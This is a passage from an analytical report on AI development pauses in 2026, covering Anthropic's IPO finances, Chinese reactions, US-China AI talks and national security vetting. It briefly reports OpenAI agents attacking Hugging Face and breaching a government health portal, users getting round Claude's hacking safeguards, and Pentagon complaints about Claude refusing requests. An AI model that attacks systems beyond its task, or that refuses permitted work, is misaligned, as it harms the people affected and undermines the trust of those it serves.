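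The price does show that investors didn't panic. Some may even have liked the delay. *Anthropic-Aktie* offers the interpretation that investors may expect a company that puts safety before speed to fare better with regulators. A company whose model weights are stolen loses much of what its shareholders own, so spending six weeks protecting the weights could be good business.

### How investors push a company to keep going

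Investors don't need to object to a pause in order to shorten it. The company's debts and spending contracts do some of the work.

Customers mostly pay Anthropic for what they use, but much of the cost of its roughly $900 billion in infrastructure commitments is fixed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth could leave it short of cash and at greater risk of defaulting on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

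How long a pause Anthropic could afford depends heavily on when its $900 billion in bills falls due. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, and Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion. The estimates here assume that revenue stays flat during a pause, and they leave out salaries and all other costs. If the bills fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, and its cash would cover the shortfall for almost six years. If they fell due over five years, it would owe $180 billion a year and run out of cash in about fourteen months.

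These schedules are invented, and the company would have ways to cope. Its revenue might keep growing for a while without new models. The company could also try to renegotiate its contracts or resell computing capacity, although that would be harder if the whole industry were pausing and nobody needed more chips. But the commitments matter more for a two-year pause than for a six-week one.

A short pause in training could save a company money. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and it attributes the change mainly to spending $5 billion on compute at short notice. A company that is short of chips can use those it frees from training to serve customers, and buy fewer elsewhere. The pause costs it money later, when it is selling an older model than its competitors are.

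Anthropic's valuation creates a different pressure. At the close on 30 November, the company was worth about 40 times its revenue over the twelve months to September. Investors pay that much only because they expect revenue to grow very quickly. If they came to expect a long pause, the share price could fall sharply, even if sales held up. That would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its employees' shares. Researchers who cared about the value of their shares might leave for a company that hadn't paused. Before the listing, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

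Shareholders have much less direct control over Anthropic than over an ordinary company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Directors who approve a costly delay can therefore point to a legal duty that allows it. The seven founders also hold a special share that gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and shareholders have no vote on the directors appointed by the independent trust. Shareholders who objected to a delay could sell their shares, but they couldn't vote the management out.

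The duty to balance these interests allows a pause but doesn't require one. Directors could also cite that duty as a reason to continue development, by arguing that Anthropic does more for humanity at the frontier than behind it.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. It also warned that its directors' wider responsibilities could conflict with financial performance and lower the value of its shares. Investors who bought shares after these warnings would find it hard to complain about a delay of a few weeks.

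Anthropic also warned investors that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, and that this "could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list everything that could go wrong in this part of a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so we can't tell from either warning how likely Anthropic thinks that outcome is.

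By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to "close the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. He also concluded that it would accept embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. In his view, the company was understating both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound as normal as possible.

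Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a delay that no other company had to match. This doesn't refute Mowshowitz, because postponing one training run while research continues is much less than slowing the company's overall progress. Anthropic now has shareholders, and it has told them that automated AI research is necessary for survival. To give up that research alone for a year, it would have to tell them that the plan they had invested in was on hold. In the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that its capabilities could outpace safety.

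Firms also face some pressure to slow down. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before the delay, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Losing such people hurts a company that recruits partly on its reputation for caution. A serious accident would do more damage, and Anthropic's prospectus mentions that even an accident at another laboratory could bring a public backlash and new regulation. Investors therefore have reasons to tolerate a delay that makes an accident less likely, especially if the delay is short and the accident would happen soon and affect the company's own customers.

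### From weeks to years

The pauses of 2026 give some support to the view that companies exaggerate the danger of slowing down. A leading developer can stop an important part of its work for several weeks and keep its customers and access to capital, so the claim that even a brief delay would be commercially fatal was wrong.

The case for short pauses never depended on that claim, though. Someone who believes that a company can pause for as long as its lead lasts would expect it to be able to delay for two to six weeks without losing that lead. To test that belief, a company would have to pause for longer than its lead, and none did.

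A long pause would also do a firm disproportionately more harm than a short one. A business that uses Claude will probably not move its software to another model because the next version is six weeks late. It might well move if the next version were a year late and OpenAI had released several better models in the meantime, and other businesses might too. Investors can also treat one postponed training run as prudence, but they would have to revise their forecasts if the company postponed every run for two years.

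A long pause would cost each company much less if its competitors stopped too. If a two-year pause only delayed every company's profits by two years, their present value would fall by about 17 percent at the discount rate used above. That is a heavy loss, but the stock market has recovered from larger ones. Companies with large fixed commitments would lose more, and some might go bankrupt. This is still a much smaller problem than losing most of one's customers to a rival, and a government could ease it by helping companies renegotiate their contracts.

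Outsiders also can't easily tell how much competition shortened the pauses of 2026. There is no public sign that an investor or customer made either company restart early. OpenAI said it restarted work as it met its new security standards. But the companies chose both the standards and the scope of the pauses, knowing how close their rivals were. Even if OpenAI would have wanted a three-month pause without competition from Google and Anthropic, outsiders would have seen only a two-week pause and the company's explanation that two weeks was enough.

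Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said in August that keeping people in charge of their civilisation would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In January Anthropic must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin training. If it extends the delay while OpenAI and Google release new models, outsiders will have a better measure of commercial pressure than anything that happened in 2026. If it begins on schedule, they won't be able to tell whether it finished the work or ran out of time.

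## Whether China would slow down too

Chinese companies were bringing their schedules forward in September 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed pauses in some of their training, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Z.ai announced that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion). It planned to spend 60 percent of this on its next GLM model and on a system that could train itself entirely.

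This fits the premise that China would not stop if the leader stopped, but it is weak evidence. The American pauses lasted only weeks, and nobody had asked Z.ai to match them. Bessent's remark that China won't pause also combines two predictions, that China would ignore a pause the United States began alone and that it would refuse one that bound both countries. A government that ignored an American pause might still accept a joint one, because it would then get American restraint in return for its own.

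### What Chinese critics object to

Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote on 11 September that people who already have resources can bear a pause, but people still building their careers cannot. He argued that slowing down is a precaution for a market leader, while a general pause threatens to shut out a rising company before it can compete at the frontier. He wrote this the day before Amodei's essay came out, so he was objecting to pauses in general.

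Two days later Lin Junyang, who used to lead research on Qwen, complained that Americans were telling Chinese engineers to slow down just as they were trying to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why the same people always got to define the game and then change its rules.

These engineers don't decide Chinese policy, but anyone who is behind could raise the same objection, and its strength depends on the terms of the slowdown. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind, both countries normally advance at the same pace, and an agreement lasts one year.

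| Terms | Chinese progress during the year | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | None | Seven months |
| Both go at half speed | Six months' worth | Seven months' worth of progress, which takes 14 months to cover at half speed |
| Neither goes beyond today's best American model | Seven months' worth, then a wait | None |
| Neither goes more than five months beyond today's best American model | Twelve months' worth | None |

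Zhang's complaint is fair for the terms in the first two rows, which preserve the American lead. A common ceiling, as in the last two rows, holds American companies back and lets Chinese ones catch up, although that might take longer than a year if Chinese companies had fewer new American models to learn from. The terms that Beijing would find easiest to accept would therefore end the lead that both Trump and Amodei want to keep. American companies might regain it fairly quickly after a restart, since they have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese companies.

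The Chinese government's public answer was vaguer than the engineers' posts. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper efforts to govern AI, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. Guo was criticising the American debate, and in these remarks he neither accepted nor refused a limit on development.

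In a commentary described by Exame, Global Times accused Amodei of proposing a quiet AI Cold War that would widen the American lead through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies and shut China out of global governance. The accusation is partly true, because Amodei says openly that he wants to widen the lead.

The other part of the charge, that the safety concerns are a pretext, is harder to believe. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert whom Qi interviewed, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said each wanted the others to slow down while it kept running. But OpenAI had announced its August pause four weeks earlier. Ma's view of American companies is much like Bessent's view of China. If each side expects the other to keep going, both will keep going, even if they would rather stop.

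An opinion article in The Brussels Times (2026) gives reasons why China would refuse even a sincere offer to slow down. Chinese models seem to be getting closer to the frontier. China is also adding electricity generation much faster than the United States and can connect data centres to the grid without a political fight. Agreeing now would mean accepting a limit just as these advantages begin to show.

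The same facts could support the opposite conclusion. If time favours China, it gains by postponing the decisive stage of AI development until it has more power plants and better chips. A pause that limited training but let both countries keep building infrastructure might suit it. However, the forecast that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027 suggests that time doesn't yet favour China in chips.

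### Superintelligence or wide adoption

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States and China as pursuing different AI strategies, although Americans who want to win the AI race usually assume that China's leaders share their goal. The United States invests in the most advanced chips and models, on the theory that the best AI will bring an advantage that rivals can't overcome. China competes in models too, but its main emphasis is on getting "good enough" open-source AI into as much of its economy as possible, exporting it to developing countries and building it into physical machines.

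Chinese policy documents fit this description fairly well. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets under its "AI Plus" programme for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI and don't specify how capable the best models should be. A 2017 plan is more competitive, aiming to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

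Scholars disagree about the aims behind the documents. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race might help start one. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that the Chinese state does want general AI, and that Wuhan's programme of building AI into the city's industries is an alternative route to it. If they are right, the emphasis on adoption doesn't show a lack of interest in superintelligence.

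Some Chinese companies and laboratories clearly want to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that general AI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the goal. A year later Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Lab, wrote a paper with ByteDance engineers and others that describes five stages towards systems that can improve their own code. Exame reports that the paper appeared in the same week as the complaints about slowing down.

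Jeffrey Ding doubts that China is good at adoption. According to ChinAI, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and people between civilian and military industries. Anthropic expects such sharing to turn good Chinese models quickly into military power. If Ding is right, the Chinese government may be promoting adoption because China is weak at it, and the United States would lose less than Anthropic fears by letting China catch up under a common ceiling.

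A government that mainly wants AI to be widely used would give up less by agreeing to a pause in frontier training, because factories and hospitals could keep installing existing models. It may also see less need for a pause, since it hasn't committed much to the systems that frighten Amodei.

There is less doubt that China's companies would obey an order to slow down. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was to begin. They then spent about two years tightening control over the country's technology companies. Beijing was protecting its own authority, so this is weak evidence of whether it would restrain those companies as part of a bargain with Washington. But it does show that the companies' objections would not stop Beijing if it wanted a slowdown.

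### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 the two governments made AI part of their trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese president Xi Jinping then visited Washington. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and had agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

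*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text kept "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording.

Neither text limits how fast either country trains, releases or automates AI. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the White House also gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share. According to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two sides could keep talking and jointly prevent misuse of AI. Trump said he wanted AI left "exactly where it is".

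In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo explains that to set up the channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share, find technical staff to run the system and protect any sensitive information they exchanged. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

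An incident channel could make an agreement on pace more likely, although it doesn't add any time itself. The two governments will slow down together only if both are afraid, and news of real accidents might frighten them. But most of the accidents that made headlines in 2026 came from American laboratories. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, according to Australia, breached a government health data portal. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American companies are careless and that Chinese companies don't need to change anything.

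Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation on AI difficult. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks.

### What followed in November

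Bessent sounded more ambitious before the next meeting, saying on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Agreed testing methods would help prepare for a pause, since any agreement that depends on how dangerous a model is needs a common way to assess the danger. Bessent added that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

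After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a promise that Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024 about nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the meeting refers only to keeping AI under human control and includes no military limits, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

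Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that the governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel.

Trump gave two different accounts of his position that week. He told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything that stifled the technology. But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. It is hard to know which to believe. The Fox remark is the closest either president has come to proposing joint limits, but Trump gave no details.

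CNA also quotes Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, who thinks talks on AI safety have probably become less likely. A scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China exposed a fight inside the American administration, and Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". Trump may also have less to offer than he did in September, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November.

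### The World AI Cooperation Organization

While negotiating with Washington, China was also setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025. China and its partners founded it on 29 July 2026. The Brussels Times describes it as a body of governments centred on open-source models and the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America).

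Xi explained the thinking in a speech in Shanghai that month. He said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At a later summit of BRICS, a group of large developing countries, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform.

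An organisation like this would struggle to run a slowdown, because its purpose is to spread AI and members who join for cheap models have little reason to vote for fewer of them. Open-weight models also can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. The Brussels Times suggests that China's talk of responsible governance is partly a business opportunity, which would grow if American companies slowed down. But China could support a limit on the most advanced models and still share older ones.

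Chinese officials and scientists do support some limits, at least in words. Xi has said repeatedly that AI must remain under human control. In a September article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main arena of rivalry between the great powers, but also asked for strong safety frameworks and global governance. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, among them Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

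That is close to the limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants, and Chinese scientists accepted the principle two years before he proposed it. But it doesn't limit speed. A laboratory whose managers approved every step could build Zhou's self-improving system as fast as it liked. "Human control" has the same weakness, because the people in control can still choose the speed.

### Chip controls and cooperation

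Amodei concedes that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China. But he also wants to deny China advanced chips, and it isn't obvious why its government would slow down at the request of people trying to hold it back.

On 16 November, for example, the US Commerce Department announced its licensing rule for overseas data centres, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. The rule took effect on the 19th, the same day Trump and Xi met to talk about cooperating on AI, among other things.

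Advocates of export controls can answer that the controls give Washington something to trade. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, says that stopping the spiral of export controls is "very important for China", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump*. If so, Beijing might accept limits on its own companies in exchange for relief. This works only if the United States is willing to lift the controls, but Amodei wants to keep them because they protect the American lead in case China cheats.

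The United States and China have each held back before on condition that the other did too. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved these measures under a truce, which they have since extended to 10 January 2027. But each could see at once if the other stopped a shipment, whereas in an AI pause each might have to trust the other about work inside laboratories.

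Chips may also be losing some of their value as a bargaining tool. TechRadar reports that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor Chinese buyers can get through approved licences, and that Bessent has seen few orders for it as China tries to build its own supply. Trump has suggested selling China the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. If the Chinese government expected to have good chips of its own by then, it would make few concessions to get them.

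Pressing China harder could backfire. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that this is "likely to be a pretty big red line" for Beijing. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. McGuire thinks China resists cooperation partly because it believes it can catch up, which suggests a wider lead might make it more willing to cooperate. In Roussel's model, however, a state that is far behind may race because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Nobody has good evidence about which describes the Chinese government.

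Washington could avoid some of the tension by proposing a joint limit on using AI to build its successors. This would first constrain the companies that have automated the most research, which are probably American. China could agree to it early without giving up much, even with chip controls in place. Americans would object, because they would have to slow down before their rivals did.

### What would show that China is willing to reciprocate

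China can make statements about human control without giving anything up, so they are weak evidence of whether it would slow down. Even a small, conditional rule that held back a Chinese company would be much stronger evidence. For example, Beijing could announce that its developers must wait 60 days before using a new model in AI research for as long as American companies do the same. If the United States adopted Amodei's waiting period and China ignored it, that would be much better evidence for Bessent's view than anything available now.

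The incident channel could provide evidence sooner. Triolo's first requirement is a domestic rule that makes companies report accidents, and outsiders could see whether China writes one. It would be stronger evidence if China told the United States about an accident at one of its own laboratories, because that would mean admitting a weakness to a rival. Chinese complaints about OpenAI's agents would be weak evidence.

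China's choice of negotiators matters as well. The September talks on AI took place inside a trade negotiation, where the obvious subjects are tariffs and chips. If China sent people who test models for a living, and they compared results with their American counterparts, that would suggest China took the dangers seriously. This would be less likely if its negotiators used every meeting to ask for chips and offered nothing in return.

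Slower Chinese progress could easily be mistaken for a deliberate slowdown. Z.ai reportedly missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 in November partly because American companies had made their models harder to copy. A laboratory that was deliberately slowing down would move chips from training to serving customers or to safety research, or at least announce in advance that it would. Z.ai has told investors how it plans to spend 20 billion yuan, so a change in that plan would help show whether a slowdown was deliberate.

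China's response would also depend on whether the dialogue survives the dispute over chips. It survived November, when Xi received Trump three days after the new rule and, by the Chinese account, pledged more cooperation on AI. China has also extended its suspension of some limits on mineral exports until January, according to Sky News Arabia. But Beijing has other reasons to keep Trump friendly, mainly that it hopes to avoid further controls.

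The quickest way to learn more about whether China would slow down would be for the United States to propose it. Trump has publicly opposed slowing down, so Xi has had no public American proposal to respond to. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the trade truce runs out.

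## Whether national security institutions speed AI up or restrain it

Before proposing a joint slowdown to Xi, an American president would probably ask his defence and intelligence chiefs whether slowing down would endanger the country. Some people expect them to advise caution, because they guard dangerous technology and might see sooner than most how dangerous AI had become. Others expect them to press for speed, because their job is to keep rivals from getting ahead.

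### Why security officials might want speed

Defence planners prepare for the worst that a rival could plausibly be doing, because underestimating a rival may lose them a war, which is worse than wasting money by overestimating it. This makes it hard for them to recommend a pause. In one version of RAND's stag hunt, a country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too, and an official who plans for the worst will rarely be that sure.

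Preparing for the worst has misled governments before. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, intelligence analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The new estimate didn't slow the Minuteman missile programme, which the earlier fear had helped to justify, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 of the missiles.

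Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely because it hides restraint as well as weapons. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 while secretly expanding its own programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. If AI laboratories worked under military secrecy, China might be unable to tell that they had slowed down, and would have no reason to slow down in return.

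Budgets and careers can also favour speed. An agency can justify a larger budget by pointing to a capability its rival has and it lacks, while officials are unlikely to be promoted for a weapon that both sides decided not to build. This matters less for frontier AI than it did for missiles, because the armed forces aren't the main customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, the full $200 million is about 0.3 percent of a year's revenue at its latest rate, so defence spending can't determine how fast its research moves.

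### A Manhattan Project for AI

The clearest official call for speed came in November 2024 from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress. Its first recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI orders the highest military priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill them first.

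The commission can only advise, and its report contained little evidence that China had a comparable programme. The companies also turned out not to need government money. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion today, and Anthropic alone has committed some thirty times that to computing power and data centres. Government priority for chips and electricity could still speed up the work, but a public programme would affect control of the work more than total spending.

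In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and predicted that the US government would take over advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028. He thought no private company could handle superintelligence, because it could not keep Chinese spies out and should not hold so much military power.

Aschenbrenner wanted speed partly so that the United States would have a large enough lead to slow down. He wrote that a lead of one to two years would be much safer than a lead of one to two months, because only the longer lead would leave time to fix problems. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race. This plan resembles Amodei's, but the government takes the role that Amodei gives to companies.

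Katzke and Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a project would defeat itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China couldn't safely wait for the United States to finish and would have strong reasons to sabotage the project or go to war. A smaller advantage wouldn't be worth the extra risk of losing control of the AI. They add that a successful project would give the people who ran it more power than Congress or the courts could check.

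The two sides agree that superintelligence would be decisive but disagree about what a rival does when it sees that it is losing. Aschenbrenner expects the rival to negotiate, though he also worries about last-ditch sabotage. Katzke and Futerman expect it to act before it has lost. History offers some support for each view. The Soviet Union didn't attack the United States when it was far behind in nuclear weapons, and the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. But neither government thought the other was about to gain a permanent advantage.

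A government project might nevertheless make a pause easier to carry out. If it did all the country's frontier research, its director could use the whole American lead over China for a pause. But the director would be working for people who had set up the project to beat China.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for restraint. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Work at Los Alamos continued, now with Japan as the target, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the original reason no longer applied.

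### What the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over

The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, has openly favored speed. In its AI strategy of January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the armed forces to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

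The strategy covers how quickly soldiers and staff adopt AI and sets no target for how quickly companies develop it. It could be compatible with a pause in training, since the armed forces could keep installing existing models. But a department that judges its suppliers by how fast they deliver new models is unlikely to ask them to produce fewer.

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which brought the department into conflict with Anthropic. The company would not let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Axios reported that officials threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act to make the company comply. On 3 March Hegseth instead used two separate laws to bar Anthropic's products from the department's contracts as a supply chain risk.

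Anthropic challenged both decisions and won one case. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law that doesn't require the supplier to have a hostile motive. Anthropic has contested that ruling, but until it succeeds, contractors who use its models on defence work face legal risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

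The dispute between Anthropic and the government was over permitted uses of the company's models, not how fast it built them. The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. The California judge thought it was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The appeals court found no connection to Anthropic's safety advocacy and concluded that the government acted because the company refused a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

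The government's evidence shows that the Department of War worries about AI systems that do too little. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. People who want a pause mostly have the opposite fear, that AI systems will do too much.

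The ruling could also affect a company that wants to pause. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes the court's test as whether a supplier might deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers necessary. A company that withdrew a model from the armed forces, or refused to update it for a year, might meet that test, though no court has considered such a case. A company that only postponed its next training run probably would not meet it, because its existing customers would lose nothing.

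### The intelligence chief's task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other three leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force's task is to ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World" and to protect the interests of Americans, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

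Clayton's first remarks favoured speed. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). But the group's charter also tells it to review AI risks and how companies report breaches and hacks, and to recommend how the government could respond better under its existing powers. When the group began work in mid-October, it told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

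So far the group has made companies check their models but has not intervened in how fast they develop them. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits, and on 3 December they met members of the group and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for keeping models out of systems they should not enter are due by 31 January.

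Like Amodei's embedded evaluators, the auditors could make a later slowdown easier to check. The group's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in the first half of February 2027. If the group recommends limiting the pace of development, that would be the best evidence yet that security officials can favour restraint, because they would be contradicting the president who appointed them.

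### Vetting before release

The strongest evidence that national security institutions restrain AI comes from the summer of 2026, when the US government stopped a leading AI model within days of deciding it was dangerous. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because officials worried that users could get round the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic considered the problem narrow but shut the models off for every customer. Anthropic restored access after 18 days, when the department withdrew the order.

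The order gave the government direct control of a release without any new law. It may also have affected research because, according to DW, it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. If an American laboratory had to bar foreign researchers from its best models for a year, its work would slow considerably, and some of those researchers might go to work for a rival.

An executive order signed by the president on 2 June had already given the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American secrets, a formal part in vetting AI models. The order set up classified tests of what the models can do in cyberattacks. According to Alston & Bird, the agency's director decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, and developers may then offer the government up to 30 days' access before release. Officials had considered 90 days. The order rules out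 a compulsory licence, but an article on Mondaq suggests that companies may find it hard to refuse access.

Security officials don't seem to have weakened the order. Trump postponed an earlier version in May. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, cites a report that Trump did this because Sacks, the president's technology adviser, opposed it. If the report is right, the pressure for speed came from Sacks, and the agencies ended up with a smaller version of the power planned for them.

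Officials went further than the order. By July they were deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to two people quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Michael has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't cooperate, and Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no published rule defines cooperation. Officials could use this power to slow a reckless company, but they could also use it to punish a company they find difficult, which Anthropic has reason to fear.

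Vetting delays only a model's release, so it does little to lengthen a pause. The NSA's tests cover hacking, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might pass without delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing for biological weapons, loss of control and automated research as well as hacking, with legal protection against political favouritism.

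Bills that go further appeared in Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three of them, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Only the SAFE AI Act addresses pace directly, by letting the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capability or the resources the company puts into developing them. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. On Amodei's forecast, the dangerous period would already have begun by then.

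| Measure | Who decides | What it can delay |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The NSA's director identifies the models | Release, by up to 30 days if the developer agrees |
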